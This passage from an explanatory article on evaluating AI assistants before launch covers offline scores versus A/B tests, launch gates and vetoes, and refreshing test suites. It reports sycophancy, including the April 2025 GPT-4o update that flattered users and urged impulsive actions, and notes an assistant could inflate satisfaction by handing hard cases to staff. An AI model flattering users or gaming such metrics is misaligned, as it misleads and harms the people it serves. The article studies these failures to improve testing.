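| Different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% | 31 |
| Same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 0 |
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the comparisons between tiers. An earlier batch of 90 comparisons included 22 between tiers, and in all 22 the classifier predicted more engagement but the A/B test measured less. The tier term alone corrected the direction of all 22. So the predictor did well largely because it used each model's tier, which a team knows without running a test suite.

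Within a tier, the predictor's lead over the raw score was only 3.7 points. When the researchers repeatedly resampled whole experiments, the lead ranged from 0 to 11.1 points, so it may not be real. In the earlier batch, the 68 comparisons within a tier contained one significant online effect. The predictor made 12 calls there, and the A/B tests confirmed none of them. Across both batches, the A/B tests confirmed 25 of its 54 calls within a tier and contradicted none. Some of the other 29 calls may have been correct, with effects too small for the A/B tests to detect.

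This matters because Meta uses the predictor mainly to choose between training checkpoints (saved stages of a model in training) and between system prompts, and most of those comparisons are within a tier. The 113 comparisons also provide less evidence than 113 independent ones would, since 110 of them come from five experiments and many share a control group. The team made each prediction before the corresponding experiment, but decided to split the results by tier after seeing them.

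Li and colleagues also tested five other evaluators that Meta was already using, a mix of model judges and rule-based checks. On 157 comparisons from seven experiments, the best had an F1 of 46.7% and the worst 0%, compared with 55.0% for the raw classifier score and 72.4% for the calibrated one. The figures for the top two are approximate because the researchers had to read them from screenshots. A team that used these evaluators to predict engagement would often have been misled, but if some were built to check quality, a poor match with engagement doesn't make them bad at that job.

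### Which conversations to score

The choice of test cases affected the predictions too. A team learns very little about an assistant from many turns in a logged conversation, such as greetings. Li and colleagues had a judge model read whole conversations and find the critical turns. At these turns, the next reply could substantially affect the user's progress, and a weak and a strong assistant would probably reply differently. They then cut each conversation at its most critical turn and had the candidates write the reply.

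With 100 cases, this selection had an F1 of 66.3%, compared with 32.4% for cases drawn at random from the same pool. With 500 cases it was 74.7% compared with 59.5%, and with 1,000 the advantage was under three points. (These figures use a slightly different scoring rule from the main results, so they aren't comparable with them.) Careful selection therefore seems most useful to a team that can run only a small suite. For the kettle case, the shop might skip the opening pleasantries and start each trial where the customer asks why the refund is $54.

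Letting a simulated user continue the conversation also helped. With 1,000 critical cases, F1 rose from 68.2% for a single reply to 81.9% after three more simulated turns, then fell to 76.2% after eight. Lengthening conversations worked better than adding cases. With the same total of 1,000 scored replies, 250 conversations of four replies each reached 79.8%, compared with 68.2% for 1,000 single replies. The extra turns probably show faults that a single reply can't, such as forgetting what the user said. In very long simulations, the simulated user's own oddities may start to dominate the results.

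These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best settings using the same 130 comparisons on which they measured the gains. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, three simulated turns improved F1 by 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7. Neither technique fixed the predictions in the batch where the raw score had predicted the wrong direction 22 times. Using a suite of 1,000 critical cases reduced the wrong-direction predictions to three, mainly because it produced fewer predictions, and still none were correct.

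### Nubank's versions

At Nubank, better test results went with much happier customers. Gupta and colleagues compared ten versions of the bank's card-delivery assistant, V1 to V10, with the original, V0. For each version, they plotted the change in average failure rate, as graded by the bank's judges, against the change in transactional net promoter score, a measure of satisfaction based on asking customers right after the conversation how likely they are to recommend the service. V8 and V10 had the largest drops in failure rate, about 20 to 25 points, and the largest gains in satisfaction, at 37 points. V6 barely improved on either measure.

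Gupta and colleagues take this as proof that test results predict production results, which is probably true for improvements this large. V0 could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to staff. Later versions followed a proper procedure, looked up where a missing card was, and could order a new one. They would score higher than V0 on almost any sensible measure, so much of the correlation may reflect how much the product had improved since V0.

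The shop usually has to choose between two similar versions, and the gains over V0 don't show whether the tests can tell such versions apart. Comparing each version with the one before it would be a better check. In Nubank's one comparison of this kind, a version built on GPT-5 failed less often than one built on GPT-4.1 on every criterion except conciseness, and it also did better online. The bank dropped versions with unpromising scores, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked any of them.

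Nubank built four more assistants by the same method, and satisfaction improved with all five:

| Assistant | Satisfaction | Problems solved without staff | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

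The size of the improvement before launch was a poor predictor of the gain in satisfaction. The debt assistant's failure rate fell by 3.5 points, and satisfaction rose by 40 points. The credit-limit assistant cut its failures to use the customer's account details by about 15 points and its failures of empathy by about 11 points, and satisfaction rose by 4.5 points. The assistants had different graders and customers, so a point on one test doesn't represent the same improvement as a point on another. A team therefore can't apply the relationship it learned from one product to the next.

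Satisfaction can also rise without any improvement in the assistant's answers. Gupta and colleagues note that an assistant can usually raise its satisfaction score by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to staff. Suppose 80 of the shop's customers have easy problems and 20 have hard ones, and the assistant satisfies 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, or 78% overall. If it passes all 20 hard cases to staff, satisfaction among the customers it still serves rises to 90%.

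The bank guards against this by also tracking the share of problems customers solve without staff. That share rose for four of the five assistants, so handing over more cases can't be the main reason for their gains. It fell slightly for the fifth, which explains products, and the bank attributes the drop to temporary failures in its requests to the model.

### Twenty models at GitHub Copilot

The GitHub Copilot results are less encouraging. Copilot suggests code edits inline as a developer types, and the developer can accept, dismiss or ignore them. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, published in November 2026, compares scores on five benchmarks with A/B test results for 20 candidates. The engineers developed the candidates in two phases, first building a model that suggests edits near the cursor and further away, then teaching it to also complete the line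 the developer is typing.

They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure whether two lists put the candidates in the same order. Here are some of the results:

| Score before launch | Online metric | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total on simulated editing tasks | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Total on simulated editing tasks | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
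| Ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections | Characters kept after five minutes | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Number of times the model suggests nothing | Characters kept after five minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Accepted suggestions that the candidate would have withheld | Characters kept after five minutes | 0.41 | −0.10 |

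Candidates that scored higher on the simulated editing tasks had more of their suggestions dismissed. They also showed more suggestions, so the benchmark may partly measure how often a model makes them. The values in the last three rows change sign between phases. A team that learned from the first phase to prefer a model that withholds suggestions more often would have been relying on a relationship that was reversed in the second.

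None of these correlations is significant after correction for the number of pairs tested. Most use only eight to ten candidates per phase, and with ten, a rank correlation has to be about 0.65 to be significant even in a single test. The sign changes could therefore be chance, and the weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are useless.

The most consistent pattern came from a benchmark built to resemble the online outcome. It uses recorded sessions in which developers accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion, and a judge model predicts whether they would accept the candidate's suggestion. Candidates with a better ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections had fewer dismissals in both phases. But the 95% interval for this relationship in the second phase ran from −0.92 to 0.34, so even this relationship is uncertain.

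A late candidate raised dismissals by 12.2% when the engineers changed only the model. When they tested the same model with changes to how the editor requests and displays suggestions, dismissals fell by 10.1%. A benchmark that evaluates only the model's output would give both versions the same score, so it couldn't predict this difference. The shop could have the same problem if it launched a new prompt together with a new chat window.

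### Why the results differ

The size of the changes explains much of the difference. Nubank's versions changed satisfaction by tens of points, and the tests at Meta worked best when comparing models of different tiers. In Schultzberg's worked case, half of the variation in the A/B results was noise, because the true effects were only as large as the standard error. If the effects had been ten times as large, noise would have made up only 1% of the variation. Large changes also tend to improve many things at once, so even a rough score will usually predict the direction of the result correctly.

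How well a score predicts results also depends on what it measures. Meta's classifier learned from users who came back, and its target was engagement. Upworthy's readers clicked for reasons that had little to do with clarity. *A/B Agent* (2026), a system that proposes strategies for A/B tests, reports a correlation of 0.67 between a judge model's overall rating of a strategy and its result online. Correctness had the highest correlation of any single criterion, at 0.74. The judge rated plans rather than an assistant's answers, but the result suggests that a general quality score can predict the outcome when the outcome depends on quality.

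A pre-launch score that matches the online metric more closely isn't always better. Li and colleagues stress that engagement is not the same as users' welfare, and a score that predicted engagement perfectly would also favour an assistant that keeps people talking for no good reason. If the shop trained a judge to predict which customers won't write in again, the judge might learn to give high scores to confident wrong answers.

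Selection can also weaken a correlation. The Copilot engineers used benchmark scores to decide which candidates reached an A/B test, so most of those in the analysis were already fairly good. Suppose a score has a true $R^2$ of 0.6 across all candidates and both effects are normally distributed. Even without measurement noise, $R^2$ falls to about 0.35 among the top half by score and about 0.20 among the top tenth. A score that was useful for removing the worst candidates may therefore look useless among those that remain.

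With noisy data, selection can also make pre-launch scores look more predictive than they are. Schultzberg shows that the usual noise correction can be badly wrong on a log of pre-screened changes, because it may subtract more variation than the log contains. In one example, the estimated $R^2$ was 1 when the true value was 0.6. The team can correct for this only if it knows the rule used to choose which changes reached an A/B test.

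A shop that runs one A/B test a month would need more than sixteen years to collect 200 past changes, and by then it would have replaced the assistant many times. It can still record the score change, the online effect, both standard errors and the kind of change for every launch, and note why it dropped the candidates that never reached customers. Until that log is long enough, it makes more sense to use test scores to choose candidates for A/B tests than to replace those tests.

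## How is a launch decided when the tests disagree?

A team may have a dozen results for a candidate by the time it is ready to launch, and they rarely all agree. Customers may like it even though a safety score has dropped, or it may do well on every test while the staff who tried it have doubts. The decision then depends partly on the order of the tests and on which results the team has agreed can stop a launch.

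### The usual sequence

Teams generally run the cheap tests first, so that a bad candidate wastes little time and reaches few users. The details vary, but the kitchenware shop's stages might be:

| Stage | What it can stop |
|---|---|
| Quick check on a few dozen cases | An edit that breaks something obvious, such as the restocking fee |
| Full test suites | A loss on one kind of request, such as gifts or late returns |
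| Safety tests | Refunds on a stranger's order, or dangerous advice about a hot appliance |
| Internal testing | Faults that nobody has written a case for |
| Run on copied traffic | Crashes, slow replies, high costs and trouble with unusual requests |
| Release to about 1% of users | Failures of the real tools, and bad reactions from real customers |
| A/B test | A candidate that makes the target metric or a guardrail metric worse |
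| Full release | Nothing in advance, though the team can still go back to the old version |

Engineers often call the run on copied traffic a shadow test. The software sends each customer's message to both versions but shows the customer only the current version's reply. The shop has 40,000 conversations a month, so a week of shadow testing would collect the candidate's replies in about 9,200 conversations. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand should appear about nine times. A release to 1% of customers would produce only about 92 conversations in a week, and the same fault would have a 9% chance of appearing.

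In a shadow test, the candidate version only writes the next reply in a conversation that the current version is conducting. It also can't use the real refund tool, because some customers would then get two refunds. Its actions first have real consequences in the 1% release, but that release is usually too small to show whether the candidate is better.

Some results are blocking, which means a bad one stops the launch by itself. The team records and discusses the others to track them, but it can launch regardless. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's blocking tests at that time mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and it used its tests for made-up facts and deception more to track progress.

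It makes more sense to block a launch only for serious harms and for faults that must never return, with limits that the team sets before it sees the results, than to block it for every failed test. A refund on a stranger's order should block the shop's launch, but a slightly less friendly tone probably shouldn't, though somebody should have to explain it. Suppose the shop has 40 tests, each of which wrongly fails a sound candidate 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, a sound candidate has an 87% chance of failing at least one. If every failure were blocking, the team would soon get used to ignoring failures.

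### How GitHub Copilot chooses a model

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a full launch process for the model that suggests code edits as a developer types. The first stage has only 19 test cases. During training, the engineers test a saved copy of the model every 100 steps, and sometimes every 10 steps around a promising copy. A judge model passes or fails each answer by comparing it with examples of good and bad responses. The cases come from failures that staff found by hand, so a good score means only that those failures haven't come back.

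Copies that do well move on to four larger benchmarks. One replays recorded editing sessions, including some where the model must avoid a particular bad suggestion. Another removes pieces of working code and runs tests on what the model writes in their place. A third counts the kinds of suggestion the model makes, and how often it makes none, without scoring their quality. The fourth uses developers' past decisions to accept or reject a suggestion.

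Staff then use the best candidates in their own editors, and larger groups of people grade the output. The candidates that pass go to an A/B test on a small random share of users for 5 to 14 days. A candidate can launch only if it achieves the improvement the engineers wanted and no guardrail metric gets significantly worse. Even then, the engineers delay the launch if the results are too uncertain to rule out harm, or if they find an unacceptable fault in internal testing.

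The 19-case check didn't exist when the engineers ran their second round of A/B tests. Two candidates in that round met all the benchmark and online criteria, but the engineers launched neither because people who tried them found that they made suggestions too often, duplicated code and put insertions in the wrong place. For example, if a developer is adding a password field after the email field, a model with the last fault writes the correct code but puts it before the email field.

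The online metrics may have failed to show this because a developer can accept a misplaced line and then move it, and the software would still count the suggestion as accepted.

The engineers later built the 19 cases from failures like these, and made the benchmark based on developers' past decisions their main benchmark. They also trained the model on 355 corrected examples of misplaced insertions, repeating each five times, and added a grader that checked only for this fault. The model they launched passed all 19 cases. They caution that this isn't independent evidence of the model's quality, because they used those cases to select it.

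They have since made an exception to the check. The next model to launch failed one of the 19 cases by duplicating code, as did every other version they evaluated in that phase. After further internal testing, they judged that the fault had limited impact and accepted it in return for better code completion.

### A 16% increase that was not significant

In the A/B test of the first model to launch, dismissed suggestions per user rose by 16.0% ± 19.1% compared with the old system. The increase wasn't a statistically significant regression (p = 0.10). But the 95% interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 35% increase, and most of that range would be a regression. With a standard error of about 9.7 percentage points (19.1/1.96), the test had an 80% chance of a significant result only if the new model changed dismissals by at least about 27%.

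"Not significant" means only that the data are compatible with no change. For a guardrail metric, a better rule is to decide beforehand how much harm is tolerable and launch only if the whole confidence interval is below that limit, which is called a non-inferiority test. If the limit is a 10% increase and the new model makes no difference, an 80% chance of passing requires a standard error of 10/2.8, or about 3.6 points. That takes more than seven times as many users as the Copilot test had.

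The engineers launched the model, which displayed suggestions 6.8% sooner and wrote 59% fewer tokens. This may have been reasonable, because developers dismiss only a few per cent of the suggestions they see, so even 35% more dismissals might be a small nuisance. But the decision seems inconsistent with their policy of waiting when they can't rule out harm.

The engineers made the opposite choice about a 200-millisecond delay before stored suggestions appear. Removing it made suggestions appear 8.9% sooner on average, while dismissals changed by +14.4% ± 25.9. Developers didn't accept significantly more suggestions or come back more often, so the engineers kept the delay.

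### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced a similar conflict in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, such as better use of feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of a user. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't.

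A small shift in the weights can be enough to cause this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal but 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. (These numbers are invented.) If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer's overall advantage is

$$2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$$

Training favours the honest answer as long as $w$ is below one third and the flattering one as soon as it is above.

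The candidate model's prompt-level tests generally looked good, including those of its behaviour, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But OpenAI's A/B metrics included thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback it had used to train the model, so a good A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed.

OpenAI's expert testers also spend a lot of time talking to each model before launch. Some reported that the GPT-4o update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores, and it chose to launch.

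The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. Researchers spend their careers improving scores, so they tend to trust measurements over a gut feeling, and with so many measurements it is easy to assume that nothing is missing. Lambert also notes that a model that remembers its users is hard to test, because testers would have to invent people whose histories cover the whole range of normal use. ChatGPT's memory made the sycophancy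 worse in some cases.

OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its longer account on May 2, it called the launch "the wrong call" and promised several changes:

- Staff would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception or unreliability could block it, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
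- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the launch process, and hands-on testing would count for more.
- In some cases, users could volunteer to try a new version early and comment on it.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### OpenAI's launches since then

In 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance on ChatGPT but didn't test for it before a launch. By August 2026, it was running such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests of emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm for an update to the models behind ChatGPT. In these tests, a simulated user tries to draw bad answers out of the model over a long conversation.

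In a prompt-level test, the share of messages that violated OpenAI's self-harm policy tripled, from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. In online experiments, however, OpenAI did not see more undesirable responses about self-harm. It launched the update and said that it would keep monitoring and investigate why the results differed.

There are reasonable arguments for this decision. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so their failure rates don't describe ordinary use. On a separate set of difficult prompts drawn from real use, the self-harm score only fell from 93.7% to 93.4%. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored only 83.9% on the simulated conversations.

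The online evidence is hard to judge, though. Conversations about self-harm are presumably a small share of ChatGPT's traffic, and an experiment can easily miss a threefold increase in something rare. OpenAI gives no sample size or confidence interval for its finding. It also doesn't say what score would have blocked the launch, so outsiders can't tell whether the result was within an agreed limit or the company made an exception.

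GPT-5.6 Sol also did significantly worse on sexual content and gore. For sexual content, OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model to stop graphic material from reaching users. A team can often do something similar when a candidate is better overall but has one known fault. For example, the shop could launch its new prompt and have ordinary software reject any refund on another customer's order.

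Outsiders usually see only part of the evidence. In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) notes that the results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, come from offline tests unless it says otherwise. A brief from Georgetown Law criticises the company for publishing occasional snapshots, based on metrics it chose itself, that don't show whether harms are declining. In September 2026 OpenAI itself added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

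### Sycophancy in current models

Independent tests suggest sycophancy is still common. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 conversations that invite it. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4%. Of the failures the graders cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test suite of single questions would probably miss most of them.

Telling the models to put accuracy first cut these rates to 3.1% and 7.4%. But *FIGS* also includes 110 conversations in which a good reply would validate the user. In those, the same instruction raised Astra's failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5% and Gemini's from 5.5% to 41.8%. A launch test for sycophancy therefore needs both kinds of conversation, just as the shop's suite needs refund requests that the assistant should refuse.

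A low average can also hide a high rate of sycophancy on particular topics. Willison quotes Anthropic's study of people who ask its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Results may also depend on how testers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares how four models respond to the same prompts through their chat interfaces and through their APIs, the connections that software uses. As the title indicates, the results can differ. A team that tests only through the API may be measuring slightly different behavior from what its users get.

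Users may not want sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money. Before some of the decisions, they chatted with either an ordinary model or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do, and the more sycophantic model was 59 points more likely. Participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and enjoyed it less.

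Conlon and Schwardmann also sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as their ordinary model, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. They suggest that current models may already give close to the amount of validation users like best.

This doesn't fit easily with the GPT-4o update, which users seemed to like in the A/B test. That update may have been less extreme than the experimental model, or people may give a thumbs-up to a pleasant answer that they wouldn't call useful if asked. If the second explanation is right, OpenAI might have caught the problem by asking users in its A/B test whether the answers were useful.

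### The same conflict, decided in opposite ways

GitHub and OpenAI each had a candidate that did well on benchmarks and in A/B tests but worried the people who had used it. GitHub's engineers held their candidate back, and OpenAI launched its own.

GitHub's testers could make their case more easily than OpenAI's. They could point to a line of code in the wrong place, which any programmer would recognise as a mistake, and their colleagues could turn it into a test. OpenAI's testers had a vague impression that something was wrong, which some of them connected with tone. They were right, but this was harder to see in April 2025 than it is now.

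OpenAI had more reason to wait, however. A developer can delete a misplaced line in a second, but encouraging someone to act on an impulse may do irreversible harm. OpenAI says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Neither case shows how much weight a tester's objection usually deserves. The testers were right about GPT-4o, but GitHub didn't launch its two candidates, so nobody knows whether most developers would have minded them. Testers may also have objected to many other models that turned out to be fine, since those cases attract much less attention than a failed launch.

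### Who should decide?

Some people would let randomised results decide, because experts are poor at predicting what will help users. At Microsoft, about two thirds of the ideas tested failed to improve their target metric. In GitHub's second phase, at least five of the ten candidates significantly reduced the number of suggested characters that developers accepted and kept, even though they had passed the benchmarks and internal testing. Agreeing on a metric beforehand also makes it harder for a senior person to overturn a result they dislike.

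OpenAI might have caught the problem with different metrics, as supporters of this position can argue. It could have asked users how useful the advice was, or had experts grade conversations from both groups. But somebody has to suspect a problem before they can choose a metric for it, and even a perfect A/B test can only measure harm by exposing some users to it.

Prompt-level tests avoid that harm, which is the best argument for basing the decision on them. A team can also write down what the product must never do, apply the same standard to every candidate, and find a rare fault by testing the situations where it occurs. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, blames the GPT-4o failure on the lack of the right tests. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy and was already worried about it, so it could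 have written a test for it.

But sjadler also asks what such a test would have shown. Somebody has to decide which score is bad enough to stop a launch. A rule against any sycophancy would block every model whose results *FIGS* reports, and a rule against any significant drop in a safety score would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol. A test suite also covers only faults that somebody has thought of. GitHub's suite, for example, could cover misplaced insertions only after testers had found them.

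The remaining position is that experts should be able to veto a launch. People are asked to use a candidate freely because they can notice faults that no test or metric covers. Lambert cites a rule of thumb from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, that when the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. In those cases, the data are usually accurate but measure the wrong thing.

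A veto can be worthwhile even if the experts are usually wrong. Suppose 5% of the candidates that pass every other test have a serious hidden fault, and the testers object to 60% of these and to 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, they will object to 30 faulty ones and 95 sound ones, so only 24% of their objections are right. Let $H$ be the cost of launching a faulty candidate and $D$ the cost of delaying a sound one. If they object, holding the candidate back is cheaper on average when

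$$0.24\,H > 0.76\,D$$

This is true whenever a bad launch does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a needless delay. That is very probably the case for a change to the personality of a model with hundreds of millions of users, but it may not be for a new greeting in the shop's chat window.

The three positions can be combined because each is strongest on a different question. Prompt-level tests should be able to block a launch over harms the team can specify. The team should use the A/B test to decide whether the candidate helps users, since nothing else measures that directly. If experts find a problem that neither method covers, they should be able to pause the launch while the team investigates.

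### How to make a veto accountable

Testers who veto a launch may have seen a problem that the metrics don't cover. GitHub's A/B test showed how many suggestions developers accepted, but it couldn't show whether the code was in the right place. A veto can also let taste override evidence, because staff who have used the old version for months may dislike anything unfamiliar. A wrong veto is hard to discover because the rejected version never reaches users.

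Anyone who objects to a launch should have to write down their reasons, include some conversations that show the problem, and say what would change their mind. If they have only a vague feeling, they might first spend a day collecting examples. Other testers can then read pairs of conversations, one from the candidate and one from the current version, without knowing which is which, and choose the one that has the problem. If the two versions were alike, testers would pick the candidate in 15 or more of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. They should read whole conversations, since a fault like sycophancy may not appear in the first reply.

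The team next turns the objection into a test case. Suppose the shop's support staff feel that the new assistant hurries people into refunds. The team writes a case in which the kettle's lid is broken and the customer would be happy with a new lid. It runs both versions 20 times. The candidate offers a refund without mentioning a replacement in 13 trials, compared with two for the current version. The staff were right, and the team can now use this case to check whether a new prompt fixes the problem. If both versions had done this only twice, the team would have little reason to keep holding the candidate back for this fault.

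A veto also needs a time limit, or one uneasy person could delay a launch for months. After a week, say, a named manager could decide whether to launch and record the reason. Georgetown Law (2025) similarly recommends that AI companies assign executives responsibility for sycophancy, publish the approvals that a release requires, and document who authorised each release. The record should include launches that went ahead over an objection, since someone should be responsible for those decisions too.

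Finally, the team should check whether the objection was right. If the team overruled it, they can look for the predicted fault in transcripts from the A/B test and after launch. If they upheld it, they can run the candidate on copied traffic and count how often the fault occurs. If the fault is harmless enough, they can also A/B test the candidate on a small share of users.

After testers have raised a few dozen objections, the team can estimate how often they are right. If only one objection in twenty is correct, holding a candidate back is worthwhile only when a bad launch would do more than 19 times as much harm as the delay.

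## When should the criteria change after launch?

Suppose the kitchenware shop cuts its restocking fee from 10% to 5%. The right refund for the $60 kettle is now $57, but the test case still requires $54, so an assistant that follows the new policy fails. The shop has to correct the case on the day the policy changes. This kind of revision is easy because somebody announced the change, but usually the team has to notice for itself that its criteria no longer fit the product.

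### Signs that criteria are out of date

People may start using the product for things the test suite doesn't cover. Developers now give coding agents longer and more complicated jobs than they used to. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the makers of Cursor, a programming tool, refresh their test suite every few months. Between the first and third versions of the suite, the tasks roughly doubled in both lines of code and number of files. The shop could track the share of conversations that don't match any of the kinds in its suite. If that share has risen from 4% at launch to 15% now, the suite needs new cases.

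Live conversations may also contain new failures. More customers might write in again, or the assistant might hand more cases to staff, even though every test still passes.

A test also becomes less useful as scores approach 100%. If the current version passes 98% of cases, even a perfect candidate can gain only two percentage points, and by the earlier formula the shop would need about 380 cases to detect that gain reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that recent models scored almost perfectly on the company's standard test for disallowed content, so the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes. OpenAI introduced a harder set of long conversations that resemble real use.

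When models score near a test's ceiling, the results can also depend more on how the analyst calculates them. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the calculation lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

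A suite that is too easy can hide a large improvement. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a startup that makes code review software, was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo had tested it on one-shot coding tasks, which a model has to solve in a single attempt, and these didn't capture its gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built new tests for agents that work over many steps, which showed the progress much more clearly. Anthropic sells the model and gives no figures, so it is hard to say how much Qodo had missed. But a team in this position could easily have rejected a better model because its score hadn't improved.

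As a product improves, a growing share of its failures may be valid answers that the grader marks wrong. Suppose the shop's graders wrongly reject the answer in 2% of cases, whichever version wrote it. These mistakes account for one in fifteen failures when the assistant fails 30% of cases, and half when it fails 4%. Jain mentions that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after it found flawed tests in nearly 60% of the problems that models hadn't solved. Models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

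The most worrying sign is a score that rises while users see no gain. HealthBench can reward padding, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) therefore subtracts about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points for shorter answers at the same rate. GPT-5.1 Instant led GPT-5.3 Instant by 2.9 points before this adjustment, but both score 49.6 after it, so by this estimate the whole lead came from length.

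Before the shop blames its criteria, though, it should check that its A/B tests could have detected a gain. With 20,000 customers in each group, a test will usually miss an improvement of half a point.

### One revision from start to finish

If the shop starts selling gift cards, the team needs new conversations to test how well the assistant handles questions about them. Girme and colleagues suggest sampling 5% of live traffic every day, with personal details removed. At 40,000 conversations a month, the shop would sample about 2,000. Programs and judge models check the sample, people read the flagged conversations, and a product manager reviews the findings every week.

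hamel.dev recommends reading at least 100 new conversations every two to four weeks, plus 10 to 20 unusual ones a week in between. The team should also do a full review after an incident or a major change. Some of the conversations should be random, because the existing graders mostly flag the faults that the team built them to find.

In one random batch, the reader finds a customer who paid for the $60 kettle with a $20 gift card and $40 from a bank card. The assistant refunded the correct $57 and told the customer that all of it would go to the bank card. But the payment system returned $20 to the gift card and $37 to the bank card, so the customer wrote in again to ask about the missing $20. The team searches the logs and finds 40 refunds for similar orders. In 31 of them, the assistant was wrong about where the money would go.

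The new criterion is that the assistant must correctly state how much money goes back to each card. The team writes 12 cases, including some for orders paid entirely by bank card, where the assistant shouldn't mention a gift card.

A program can compare the amounts in the reply with the payment record, but it might reject a customer-friendly reply such as "the rest goes back to your bank card". A judge model could understand that wording, but the team would need to compare its grades with human ones. In a simplified example from Girme and colleagues, a judge agreed with a product manager on only 78% of replies because it treated accurate paraphrases as errors. A clearer rubric and a few examples raised agreement to 88%.

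The team then adds the cases to the suite and runs the current version, which passes three of the 12. If failures on the new cases blocked a launch immediately, the shop would reject candidates that are no worse than the assistant its customers already have. At first, it makes more sense to require only that a candidate do no worse on these cases than the current version. Once a candidate fixes the fault, the team can let failures on these cases block a launch if it considers a wrong message about money serious enough.

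### What happens to solved cases

Cases that the assistant reliably passes no longer help the team improve it, but they can show when a later change breaks something. Anthropic says these cases can "graduate" into the regression suite, which the team runs continuously and which should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. The shop should repeat a case many times before moving it, because three passes out of three are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%.

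Even a good candidate will usually fail at least one case in a large regression suite by chance, so the team can rerun each failed case several times before deciding whether to block the launch.

hamel.dev advises teams to run a test less often, or retire it, if everything keeps passing. Tests that need a judge model should go sooner than cheap ones. This seems right for a case about tone, but a check for refunds on a stranger's order costs almost nothing to run, so the shop should keep it even if it never fails. OpenAI retired two of its tests for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a file or web page try to redirect a model, because recent models had reached the ceiling.

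A team should drop or replace a test case at once if it enforces an old policy or a model has seen it in training. Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5 had an advantage on Cursor's test suite because the model's training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code.

Retired cases are worth keeping, because a new model may fail at something the old one always did well. The shop could run a short regression suite for prompt edits and the whole archive when it changes the model.

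### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance and mental health

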